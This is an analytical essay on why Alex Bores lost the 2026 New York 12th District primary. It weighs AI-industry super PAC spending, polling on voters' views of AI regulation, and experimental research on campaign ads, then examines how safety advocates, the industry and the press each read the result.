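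This makes a Lasher victory unsurprising, but it does less to explain his strength on the Upper East Side, where Bores had the local advantage. Age may partly explain it. In Public Policy Polling's survey, Bores led Lasher 31% to 22% among voters aged 18 to 45 but trailed him 19% to 10% among those over 65. AARP's poll had Lasher 11 points ahead among voters aged 50 and over. Emerson, however, found that both candidates drew support across age groups and that the split by sex was clearer. Men favored Bores 27% to 19%, and women favored Lasher 24% to 15%.

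Attack ads could have caused Bores's weakness among older voters. Of those over 65, 26% had an unfavorable view of him, compared with 10% of the youngest group. Yet the older voters had not heard more about him, and 58% of each group described what they had heard as mostly negative, so the two groups seem to have heard similar news. Older voters may have been more receptive to the attacks, or they may have been more loyal to Nadler and known Bores less well to begin with.

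The evidence from after the May polls is also ambiguous. In the four polls that month that covered voters of all ages, Bores averaged about 22% and Lasher about 20%. Lasher then won by 4 points, so the voters who decided late seem to have preferred him. Think Big spent nearly $4 million in June, which fits the idea that its ads hurt Bores. But the AI groups supporting Bores spent about $12.5 million in the same weeks, more than three times as much. If ads moved votes in proportion to their cost, Bores should have gained on Lasher, unless Bloomberg's money offset the advantage.

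The $8 million of attacks on Bores may have decided the race, but so may Bloomberg's $10 million. His super PAC spent more than Think Big and promoted the only candidate in a position to beat Bores. Ads for a candidate and ads against a rival may not be equally effective per dollar, but the result doesn't show which were more effective here.

Voters' unease about the money spent supporting Bores is the hardest explanation for his loss to assess. Lasher and Schlossberg clearly thought the money was a good line of attack, and Lasher returned to it in his victory speech, telling the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." But no published poll included a question about whether the money had put voters off. Bores could have lost several thousand votes over it, or almost none.

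Lasher probably had a modest advantage without the AI fight, and the attack ads probably lost Bores some votes. Since 2% of voters could have reversed the outcome, those votes might have been enough to decide the race. Nobody can tell from the result alone whether they were, because the final margin is the sum of all the influences on it. Two invented accounts, measured in percentage points of Bores's margin over Lasher, fit the actual result equally well.

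| Effect on Bores's margin | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Lasher's base and endorsements | 0 | −6 |
| Attack ads | −6 | −1 |
| Bloomberg's ads | −4 | −3 |
| Ads for Bores | +6 | +6 |
| **Result** | **−4** | **−4** |

If Think Big had stayed out and nothing else had changed, Bores would have won by 2 points in Account A and still lost by 3 in Account B. But other things probably would have changed, since much of the money for Bores was a response to the attacks. If both AI networks had stayed out, he would have lost by 4 points in Account A and by 9 in Account B. So it is possible that the ads against him were very effective and that the AI fight as a whole still made no difference to the outcome.

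More detailed results from the district would help only a little in separating the causes of the loss. The television and online ads ran in one media market during the same few weeks, so no part of the district went unexposed and could serve as a comparison. Researchers would need an experiment that kept the ads from some randomly chosen voters, or a comparison of many races with different mixes of money, endorsements and opponents.

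### Two supporters of the same law

Bores's run was a poor indicator of where Democratic voters stood on AI, though NOTUS reported that people saw it as a likely one. A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC described the contest to The New Republic as one between "the author of the RAISE Act and a cosponsor." Voters who opposed AI rules therefore had no obvious way to express that by choosing between the front-runners.

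The vote could easily have split 39 to 35 between Lasher and Bores whether every Democrat in the district favored the RAISE Act or every one opposed it. In either case, voters would still have had to choose between the two men on other grounds, such as experience, endorsements or neighborhood.

Lasher and Bores together won almost 74% of the vote, but this is also weak evidence of support for the AI law they both sponsored. Lasher campaigned on housing and affordability, and many of his voters may not have known that he had anything to do with AI. The leading candidates differed little on other subjects. In an interview with The New Yorker, Bores could not name a single policy disagreement with Lasher.

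The result shows at most a little about how much weight voters give AI when they choose a candidate. Bores made AI much more central to his campaign than Lasher did, but this was not enough to win him the seat. Some people may have voted for him for that reason, and others because of his union endorsements or because they lived on the East Side, but ballots do not record voters' reasons. A race between a supporter and an opponent of the RAISE Act would have been more informative, especially if the opponent's ads had argued against the law itself.

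## How much voters care about AI: surveys and experiments

The ballots in New York could not show how much voters cared about AI, but pollsters can ask them directly. Some poll questions measure opinion, such as whether AI is dangerous or whether government should do more about it. Others measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters when they choose a candidate. A voter can want strict AI rules and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices, and in 2026 a majority of Americans seem to have been in roughly that position.

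### What voters think

The table below draws on polls by NBC News (2026) and Fox News (2026), and on two waves of a University of Pennsylvania survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also includes polls from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), by the political magazine The Argument, and *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research.

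| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | Jan. 22–25 | 8,559 people | Would AI smarter than humans be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful? | Harmful 69%, beneficial 17% |
| Annenberg | Feb. 17–Mar. 20 | 1,330 adults | Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
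| NBC News | Feb. 27–Mar. 3 | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks, or its risks the benefits? | Risks 57%, benefits 34% |
| Fox News | Apr. 17–20 | 1,001 registered voters | Which party would handle AI better? | Democrats 51%, Republicans 46% |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | Likely 27% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adults | Same as in the spring | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |

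The Annenberg question comes closest to measuring what a legislator needs to know, and majorities in both parties said government had done too little. In the spring, 77% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 53% of Republicans held this view, compared with 80%, 61% and 58% in the summer. The New York primary took place during the second wave, but the overall rise of about 3 points is within the margin of error.

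Bores claimed a higher figure in September, saying that 80% of Americans want more AI regulation, according to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026). In Annenberg's data, only Democrats reach 80%. Gioino also reports that 72% of independents wanted more regulation in the spring wave, but Annenberg's tables show 61%, from a group of just 162 people that includes those who named no party.

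Voters who want more AI regulation may not want it to come from a state legislature. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the spring who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% of respondents chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Even among Democrats, only 15% chose the states. Supporters of preemption could cite these figures, though people who want the federal government to lead may still want state laws until it does. Not everyone who wants regulation expects it to work, either. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively.

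Small changes in wording can greatly change the results. Blue Rose found that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's "future development" and 41% were pessimistic. When it asked about AI's long-term impact on society, only 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from a technology policy think tank, presented the 44–41 split as the real public mood and did not mention the other result. Its broader complaint is fair, though, because some of Blue Rose's questions make people choose between helping workers and letting tech companies profit while eliminating jobs, which makes the popular answer fairly obvious.

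Which party voters trust more on AI also depends on how the question is worded. In Fox's poll, almost no one was undecided, and Democrats had a lead within the margin of error. NBC let voters choose "both about the same" or "neither," and 57% did, while 19% trusted Democrats more on AI and 20% trusted Republicans more. By comparison, Democrats led by 20 points on healthcare and Republicans by 27 on border security. Since neither party has a clear advantage on AI, a legislator can probably write an AI bill without offending the party's own voters, but is unlikely to get much partisan credit for it.

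### How AI ranks against other issues

Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Rogelberg reports a sample of more than 6,000 people. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a related slide deck for a climate coalition, ranks AI 30th of 40 issues and describes the method. The firm asked which issue was the most important facing America, using maxdiff, a technique in which people repeatedly pick from small sets of items. This forces trade-offs that people can avoid when they rate each issue separately.

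An issue that ranks 29th can still hurt politicians. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI outranked guns, climate change and abortion in Blue Rose's polling. Politicians have lost elections over those issues. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, similarly said that polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened.

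The gap between belief and priority was most striking in The Argument's own poll, where 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% did both. That is roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction was likely, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. These figures are rough because the percentages are rounded, but expecting a catastrophe seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat AI as a voting issue. Jain and his colleagues suggested that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

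NBC did not include AI in its list of nine issues facing the country. Voters could name something else, and 1% did. The top issue was inflation and the cost of living, which 48% named first or second.

Other issues also dominated the fall polls. The economy ranked first among all voters in Pew's findings from early October (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led in Gallup's polling, reported at the end of the month (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In an October survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a Chicago research center, about eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about seven in ten wanted the same for ending the Iran war (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters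 want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). AI ranked well behind the economy and living costs in an AP-NORC survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that in an AP election-day survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

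In exit polls, large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) described voters backing ballot measures against them. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centers had already risen from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer waves, a change far too large to be noise, while views on regulation barely moved.

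CBS News (2026) reported that in Ohio's Senate race, voters who opposed data centers in their community favored the winner, Democrat Sherrod Brown. This does not show that data centers won him votes. In Annenberg's summer wave, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed data centers, so opponents would lean toward a Democrat even if the issue changed nobody's vote. The Ohio result is also a poor guide to the politics of a law like the RAISE Act, because a data center can raise a family's electricity bill, while the RAISE Act concerns disasters that most voters have never experienced.

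### Tests of AI messages

Randomized experiments can measure a message's influence on voters more directly than polls can. Researchers randomly choose which participants see the message, then compare how the two groups plan to vote.

For the climate coalition, Blue Rose tested messages that a candidate for governor could use. The table summarizes seven of them and gives each message's percentile and the firm's estimate of how much it raised support.

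| Message | Rise in support | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make decisions on healthcare, jobs and legal rights | 1.9 points | 95th |
| Require labels and safeguards against AI scams and deepfakes | 1.7 | 92nd |
| Require consent and payment for artists' work | 1.3 | 69th |
| Protect children with age checks, time limits and a ban on companion bots | 1.3 | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and Big Tech billionaires over data centers | 0.6 | 30th |
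| Oppose data centers that shift costs onto communities | 0.6 | 28th |
| Use AI to warn of extreme weather | 0.4 | 20th |

The deck gives no sample size or margin of error for these estimates, so the order of messages with similar scores means little. None of the seven messages resembles the RAISE Act's case for preventing catastrophes. The message about billionaires comes closest to the ads for Bores. It was among the weakest, but it also dealt with Trump, pollution and utility bills.

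Blue Rose's other deck seems to support the opposite strategy. In it, Blue Rose combines in-survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos made between January 2025 and March 2026, and concludes that AI-specific populism raised support for Democrats more than any other topic. The two findings may be compatible, because the deck's sample script goes well beyond attacking billionaires, warning that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and guaranteeing a new job, healthcare and housing to people who lose their jobs. ITIF objected that the 75% figure has no credible basis. Even if the video works, it is evidence of how voters respond to a huge promise of economic security, not to safety rules.

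These experiments also probably overstate what a message would do in a campaign. Participants see it in full and answer almost immediately, usually without hearing from the other side. If the best message in the table reached 40% of voters and half its effect lasted until election day, it would add about 0.4 points (1.9 × 0.4 × 0.5). The tests also measured support for Democrats or candidates for governor, so they are little help in predicting a primary between two Democrats.

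Candidates could instead try to discredit an ad by revealing who paid for it. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler 2015) tested this in a survey experiment before the AI super PACs existed. Attack ads from an unknown group worked better than the same kind of attack from a candidate, but telling people about the group's donors removed that advantage. The attacks still had some effect after the donors were disclosed.

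AI donors may be a special case because voters distrust the industry but barely know some of the companies. In a December 2025 Blue Rose survey of 4,655 people, 79% had not heard enough about Anthropic to have an opinion, compared with 35% for OpenAI. More voters have probably heard of both since then. Only 27% of Americans trusted tech companies to develop AI responsibly, so telling voters that an ad was "paid for by AI companies" might do more damage than naming any company. In New York, a candidate could have used that line against either side's ads.

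### Field experiments on campaign ads

Experiments in real campaigns avoid some of the problems of surveys. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones and concluded that the best estimate of campaign contact's average effect on candidate choice in a general election is zero. Effects were more common in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters cannot simply follow their party. Most of these experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits, so there is less evidence on television and online ads.

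Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) tested television ads in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* Early in the 2006 race for governor of Texas, the incumbent's campaign let them randomize the timing and volume of about $2 million of advertising across media markets. They interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. The ads shifted voters' preferences substantially, but most of the effect had disappeared about a week later.

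In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 real ads in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an ad moved a candidate's favorability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and its effect on vote choice was too small to distinguish from zero. Attack ads were not much more effective than positive ones, nor were primary ads much more effective than general-election ads. But presidential candidates are unusually well known, and each participant saw only one or two ads, not weeks of them.

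By these standards, Bores's race was unusually favorable to advertising, because it was a primary between similar, lesser-known candidates and many of the ads ran too late for their effects to fade much. Those conditions favored the ads for Bores and Lasher as well as the attacks. A legislator has less reason to worry about an attack in a general election. The earlier illustration of how an AI bill could hurt a legislator assumed a 3-point loss, which would be large for a general election, where most voters already know which party they will support.

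### Why AI-funded ads rarely mention AI

By August, the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large tech companies, had cataloged more than 175 ads from AI super PACs. Most of them do not discuss AI, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The Texas Tribune found the same in Texas. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $372,000 to air an ad promoting congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior." The ad's only mention of the industry was a line about investing in technology to defeat China. Another ad, for Jessica Steinmann, promised "American innovation" along with support for the police and a lower cost of living.

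The Tribune linked this silence to voters' skepticism about AI and data centers. That makes sense for Leading the Future, because an ad calling for lighter AI rules would advertise an unpopular position. It does not explain why many Texas ads from groups allied with Public First also avoided the subject, since those groups hold the popular position.

Low salience can explain both. If a Republican primary voter cares far more about loyalty to Trump than about AI, either network gets more votes for its money by talking about Trump. Its donors want a sympathetic member of Congress and care little why voters chose that person. These groups are spending millions of dollars and have good reason to find out what works, so their choices are decent evidence that AI was not the best subject for winning most of these races. A popular subject can still be worth mentioning even if another would win more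 votes. Some of the ads may also just repeat what the candidates were already saying.

This makes favorable polls less reassuring for a candidate who wrote an AI bill. The candidate can answer attacks on the bill by pointing out that most voters want more regulation, but that doesn't answer attacks on other subjects. Think Big's campaign soon moved from the RAISE Act to Palantir and ICE.

### What polls can offer a legislator

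The surveys are good evidence that voters would accept legislators regulating AI. Only 8% of Americans believe that government has done too much to regulate it, so few voters seem likely to punish a legislator for the bill itself, but that doesn't mean they would reward one for it. Gioino compares AI with gun control, on which Congress rarely acts even though close to 90% of Americans support measures such as background checks.

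Whether writing an AI bill helps or hurts a candidate depends on how many people vote on the issue, which candidate they prefer, and what the bill's opponents do. A rough calculation suggests the direct gain in votes might be small. Suppose the 6% of voters who put AI in their top two issues vote on nothing else. If 68% of them choose the candidate who wants more regulation and 32% choose the opponent, the first candidate's margin rises by about 2 points compared with an even split (6% × (0.68 − 0.32)).

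That gain would offset most of a 3-point loss from attack ads, and it could decide a close race. But the estimate is generous, since many of those voters would also care about the economy or their party, and the people most interested in AI may not share the general public's views. The candidates would also have to disagree about regulation, so against an opponent like Lasher the gain could be close to zero.

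## How supporters of AI safety rules read the loss

Bores had called the primary a test of whether AI could be checked. On the night he lost, he told supporters that "the example set here tonight was very much not the one they intended," The Information reported. By "they" he meant the rich donors he accused of being "hell-bent" on preventing AI regulation. Brad Carson of Public First and Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, made similar arguments to reporters that week.

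All three had some facts on their side, but they also had an obvious reason to talk this way. Their audience included legislators deciding whether to write AI bills, and an advocate who said publicly that other politicians were now frightened would have helped frighten them. The same people would surely have said that the attacks had backfired if Bores had won. They said it after he lost too, so their saying it is hardly evidence, and their claims depend on the facts behind them.

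### The test Bores set for himself

A week before the vote, Bores predicted in The Nation that if attack ads could defeat a candidate like him, a "chilling effect" would reach every statehouse and congressional office. The most natural reading of his loss was that the ads had worked.

His two statements can be reconciled, with some effort. The prediction depended on the ads causing his defeat, and he may have lost for other reasons. Other politicians might also see a 4-point loss as a near miss and carry on. Both explanations are plausible, but his test is less convincing because he decided only after losing that a narrow loss counts as a pass.

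Bores also played down how much the race had been about AI. "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," he said in the same speech, according to NOTUS, adding that powerful people had decided to make an example of him. That is partly fair, since Leading the Future announced its campaign against him only after he had entered the race. But he had made AI regulation central to his platform and used the attacks as a main part of his pitch to voters, so by June he was using the race to make a point about AI as much as Leading the Future was.

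Telling supporters that Bores's defeat would scare legislators everywhere gave them a reason to donate and volunteer, but it also encouraged legislators to see a defeat as a warning. After he lost, Bores had to persuade legislators not to see it that way. He had a personal interest in doing so because he planned to stay in AI politics in some form, and in September he launched a nonprofit on the subject, as Gioino reported.

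Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, wrote in October 2025 that the campaigns of Bores and Scott Wiener would show whether candidates who campaign for AI safety "get crushed by tech company money" or "tap valuable grassroots support." Wiener, a California state senator, had also written AI safety bills.

By that standard, Bores's result was mixed. He wasn't crushed, since he finished a close second with 35%, and he raised a lot from individual donors. But the money that exceeded Leading the Future's came from super PACs, which people don't usually consider grassroots support.

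Hashim also mentioned Carrick Flynn, who lost a 2022 House race with support from effective altruists. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them worry about AI. Hashim thought Flynn's loss had taught the movement that money isn't everything. Bores was a much stronger candidate, with a law to his name and a long list of local endorsements, and he came much closer to showing that the right candidate with enough money could win. He still lost, even though he had more outside money behind him than any other candidate in the race.

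### Carson's "strategic victory"

Carson told Politico that the result was "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety lobby as a whole. He mainly cited fundraising as evidence, saying, "We showed the strength of the AI safety fundraising movement."

The spending figures partly support him. Groups backing Bores spent about $18 million on ads, more than twice what Leading the Future spent attacking him. Politico attributed roughly $12 million of that to Public First, and NOTUS put the figure slightly higher. The industry's critics showed that they could raise serious money.

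But the loss was also expensive. Bores's side spent $2.25 for every dollar of attacks. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future had about $50 million in cash as of its last filing deadline, and answering $50 million of attacks at the same ratio would cost about $112 million. Leading the Future was unlikely to spend all its cash on attacks, since it mostly supports candidates, but defending many legislators at that ratio would be very hard.

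Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Politico that Carson and other advocates were trying to spin their way out of an embarrassment. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said. Kovacevich speaks for the industry, so he has an interest in making the loss look bad. His remark is also more a jab than an argument, since a favorable account of a defeat can still be accurate.

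He gave Rogelberg a better reason for doubting Carson. He said Public First's backers had wanted to claim that they had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion." They can't claim that now. Carson's remark before the vote, "We win either way," makes this a bigger problem for him. If Lasher was nearly as good on AI, the seat itself was worth far less than $12 million to Public First. Most of the money must have been meant to show that the author of an AI bill can be attacked and still win, which Public First failed to do.

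Public First did gain a reputation for backing its allies. A group that promises to defend legislators has the same credibility problem as a group that threatens them, because politicians can't know in advance whether it will spend the money. Public First spent heavily on Bores right up to the vote, including in the weeks when the outcome was most uncertain. Kovacevich accepted that part of the purpose was to show politicians that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation can count on the group's support. That promise is more believable after June than before, even though Bores lost. This is the best case for calling the race a strategic success, though it is a much more modest claim than "victory."

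Carson also said that pressure from his network's super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future in the weeks before the vote. If true, this would matter more than one House seat. The timing fits, but other things had also changed since November. The White House had become more interested in regulating the most advanced models, and OpenAI had begun to support stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of such models. Even without pressure from Public First, OpenAI might not have wanted to be associated with a super PAC attacking the author of a safety law. OpenAI declined to comment on Leading the Future, so the only source for the claim is Carson, who was crediting his own organization and did not say how he knew.

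Finally, he said Public First "would welcome another fight like Bores" because the race had made AI safety a more prominent issue. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist who works with two Silicon Valley congressmen, went further in The Information and called AI a "litmus test" for candidates everywhere.

The race made AI more prominent among reporters and political professionals, but there is little sign that it did so among voters. The economy and living costs were still far ahead of AI in the fall surveys, and even in Manhattan many of the ads were about Palantir, ICE and billionaires. Carson was probably right if he meant that politicians now expect questions about AI. To show that more people now vote on AI safety, he would need a survey in which their share rose after June, and rose more in places where people had followed the race.

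He could also sound eager for a rematch at little risk, since one seemed unlikely. Kovacevich found it hard to see a similar battle ahead. Public First sounded even more confident after the November elections, which it called "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But it was describing general elections in which most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost, and those results cannot show that Bores's defeat was a success.

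### Did the attacks help him?

The public polls cannot confirm Calvin's claim to Axios that a backlash against the attacks had helped Bores. After the vote, WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt his chances of winning.

In fairness to Calvin, Bores's side was already making the backlash argument when a poll had him ahead, so they did not invent it to excuse his defeat. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First shared the poll in March, and that it had Bores one point ahead of Lasher. Leading the Future's network had by then spent $1.95 million attacking him, and his supporters were presenting his lead as the result of the attacks. They made the same argument after he lost, and it would be more persuasive if any of them had named a result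 that would have changed their minds.

Supporters of stricter rules told Politico that Bores's close second place showed that his criticism of the tech industry appealed to voters. But they can't give his message full credit for votes they also attribute to a backlash against the attacks on him. In a hypothetical case where the backlash added 5 points to his margin against Lasher and the ads supporting him added another 6, he would have lost by 15 points without either, instead of by 4. The more of his 35% came from the backlash and super PAC support, the less of it can be attributed to his message.

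A popular message would help any legislator who wrote an AI bill and campaigned on that message. But backlash against an attack would help only if the attack were large and clumsy, the press covered it heavily, and the legislator's allies had millions of dollars to spend.

Calvin found more evidence in the fact that Leading the Future had not celebrated the loss. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he told Axios. Asked about Bores's defeat, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

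But the group had other reasons to keep quiet. The winner had co-sponsored the law that angered the group, so it had not gained an ally. Boasting about $8 million of attack ads would also have reminded voters of who had paid for them. The group might have issued the same bland statement even if it was sure its ads had worked.

Molly White predicted to Michigan Public that the winning side would use the result as a threat. That did not happen in the first few days, and most of the interpretation came from the losing side. This helps the advocates' case somewhat, because a threat is less effective when the group behind it won't claim its own success, but it doesn't show whether the ads changed votes.

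### Is Leading the Future less frightening?

Calvin's most important claim, made to Politico, was that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and had left it as one that "politicians don't seem particularly afraid of." If he was right, the chilling effect Bores had predicted was not happening, and the reason Bores lost would matter much less.

Calvin is in a good position to know whether state legislators are scared, because Encode lobbies them for AI bills. But Encode also has a strong interest in the answer, because it needs those legislators to keep writing bills. During the campaign, Calvin's colleague Adam Billen said that the ads were meant to scare legislators into submission, which helped Encode by making the danger vivid. Saying after the defeat that the scare was over also helped Encode, though both statements may have been honest.

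He spoke within days of the vote, before legislators had time to show much through their actions. If bill authors were afraid, the effects would come later, in bills that were never introduced or that lost their toughest provisions. Even then, the fear would be hard to detect, because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear has little reason to say so.

Some early evidence supported Calvin's view. Someone familiar with Leading the Future's strategy, who had less reason than Calvin to make the group look weak, said it was unlikely to repeat its negative campaign. Soon after the primary, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, released an AI plan that went much further than the RAISE Act and included public ownership of AI companies. He told The New Republic, "I'm just not afraid of them," when asked whether industry super PACs worried him.

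El-Sayed was running against concentrated wealth, so he would have said that whether he was afraid or not. He was also unlike the politicians most likely to be deterred, because he already expected opposition from well-funded groups such as AIPAC, and defying them was part of his appeal. The people whose fear matters most are little-known state legislators like Monique Priestley in Vermont, who called the attacks terrifying while they were going on. A statement from several of these legislators that they still intended to introduce bills would have been stronger evidence than quotes from Senate candidates.

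### Supporters who took it as a defeat

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly newsletter on AI, was one supporter who did not look for a hidden success in the loss. He reported in *AI #174* that Bores "unfortunately lost narrowly" and summed up the result in the table of contents as "We almost got there."

Many of Bores's donors mainly wanted him in Congress. Eric Neyman, who had urged people to give to the campaign, wrote before the vote in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that donating was among the most cost-effective opportunities he had ever encountered. He expected Bores to be a strong champion of AI safety legislation in the House, and he had come to think it more likely that a small number of votes would decide the race.

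A donation like that slightly improves a candidate's chance of winning, so the loss does not prove it was a mistake. But its value also depended on how much more Bores would have done in Congress than Lasher. That difference would seem large to someone who thinks bills mostly need a technically skilled author, and almost nonexistent to someone who mostly counts votes on the House floor. For the person counting votes, the money would have done more good in a race between a supporter and an opponent of AI rules.

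In online discussions after the vote, one supporter also criticized the choice of race, arguing that the movement should recruit moderate Democrats to run against Republican incumbents instead of concentrating on seats that a Democrat was bound to win. He or she admitted that few people worried about AI live in such districts and that outsiders who move in to run have trouble winning. Another supporter thought the left-wing Democrats who had won primaries nearby that night would be natural allies, and that persuading more centrist politicians who take the companies' money would be harder. The New York result cannot show which of these nearly opposite lessons is right, because Bores and Lasher had almost no policy differences.

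Supporters spent money in the 12th District because Bores, who had written the law, lived there and Leading the Future had chosen to attack him. But the amount was their choice. By Rogelberg's figures, pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on 2026 elections by the week of the primary, including $19 million on Bores. If the two counts cover the same groups, about two thirds of the money went to one race. Groups favoring lighter rules had put a little over a third of their spending into it ($8 million of $22 million). Carson could call the pro-safety spending a show of strength, but it left much less for candidates elsewhere, including some whose opponents actually disagreed with them about AI.

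The source of the money was an even more awkward subject. Leading the Future told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war and had put $21 million into Bores's campaign through five "dark-money super PACs." That total is higher than Politico's, and Leading the Future had little standing to criticize AI money in politics because it itself spent AI money, but Bores still had trouble dispelling the charge.

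In a statement to Newsday before the vote, Bores described the contest as "one ideology versus another," not a fight between two companies. He said teachers, tech workers, safety advocates and progressive activists had united behind him. Those groups did support him, and unions endorsed him, but they did not supply most of the outside money. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC funded by progressive groups, may have supplied little more than 1% of it. Most of the rest came from Public First and from groups funded by a crypto billionaire and an Anthropic employee.

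Without that money, Bores would have faced $8 million of attacks with little more than his own campaign budget, but accepting it let his opponents say that he had AI backers too. Public First could have weakened that argument by publishing its full donor list, which would at least have let voters check how much of the money came from Anthropic.

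## How the industry, the winner and the press read the loss

Leading the Future spent seven months trying to keep Bores out of Congress. When he lost, the group stressed its support for "strong and smart guardrails" on AI in a statement that did not name him. Politico reported that the group did not comment on whether the result reflected public opinion about AI or whether it would enter other competitive races.

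The line about guardrails was close to the group's position before the vote. On June 17 Brown and colleagues reported that it supported AI regulation, with Congress taking the lead. The way it talked about its opponents changed more. In November it had promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians around the country who played "political games" with American leadership. In June it made no such threats, even though it could have pointed to the defeat of Bores, whom it had targeted.

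This is odd if the group attacked Bores mainly to warn other politicians. A warning works better when more of them hear it, and Leading the Future had already spent the money. Vlasto also knew from Fairshake, which had boasted about Katie Porter's loss, how to publicize a defeat.

Perhaps the group thought the press had already spread the warning for free. It may also have decided that attacks like this lost it too much goodwill, which would fit the anonymous account that it was unlikely to repeat one. Outsiders can't tell which, and the group might not disclose plans for another attack.

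Two days after the primary, the group announced it would spend $600,000 to support Jay Feely, a pro-industry candidate in a competitive Republican House primary in Arizona. That was less than a tenth of what it had spent against Bores. The group had supported allies all along, so this is only weak evidence of a new strategy.

### The case that the industry won

None of Leading the Future's major donors seems to have claimed the result as a victory. City & State came closest to doing so for them, listing "Open AI" among the night's winners in its opening sentence. OpenAI had not paid for the attacks, but the basic point is reasonable because Leading the Future's target lost.

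A defender of Leading the Future could point out that the group said it would keep Bores out of the House and got that result, even though the AI groups on the other side spent more than twice as much. NOTUS counted the race among the group's first victories in a competitive election.

Bores also had about the best defense the author of an AI bill could hope for. A state legislator with an obscure bill could count on far less help, and might reasonably expect to lose too. Leading the Future had enough cash for about six more campaigns of the same size.

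The spending comparison is the weak part of this argument because Bloomberg's money for Lasher made outside spending on the two sides about equal.

Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, Rogelberg reported, so the industry could not expect a friendlier vote from the district. Leading the Future could gain only by frightening politicians elsewhere, and it was doing little of that after the primary.

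### Second thoughts within the industry

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, who had mocked the safety side for spinning its loss, thought the safety network and Leading the Future had both fallen short of what they wanted. But he told Rogelberg it was "still pretty early" to call any of their strategies a complete success or failure.

"I just am not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters," he said, and the surveys mostly support that view. He also suggested that tech companies might have little influence over legislation for now, because Democrats were likely to take over Congress and work on a bipartisan AI bill. If he was right, the more open question was what the bill would contain, including whether it would override state laws. A single House seat could affect that, but mainly if the candidates for it disagreed on those points.

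Kovacevich described Leading the Future's warning more narrowly than its critics did. He said the group targets politicians who lead a push for AI rules without the industry's input. If so, a bill's author could avoid becoming a target by consulting the industry, without dropping the bill. The RAISE Act casts doubt on that, because Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores even though he accepted a much weaker law, which the group says it supports.

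Dean Ball suggested that the group had attacked the wrong candidate. Ball had been a top AI adviser in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI as its head of strategic futures. The day after the primary, he wrote on X that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future "should have put its weight behind Bores," Politico reported. His reason was that Lasher supports a temporary halt to building data centers and Bores does not.

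For an AI company, that difference could matter more than anything in the RAISE Act, which mostly requires disclosure. A halt to construction could limit how much computing power the company can get.

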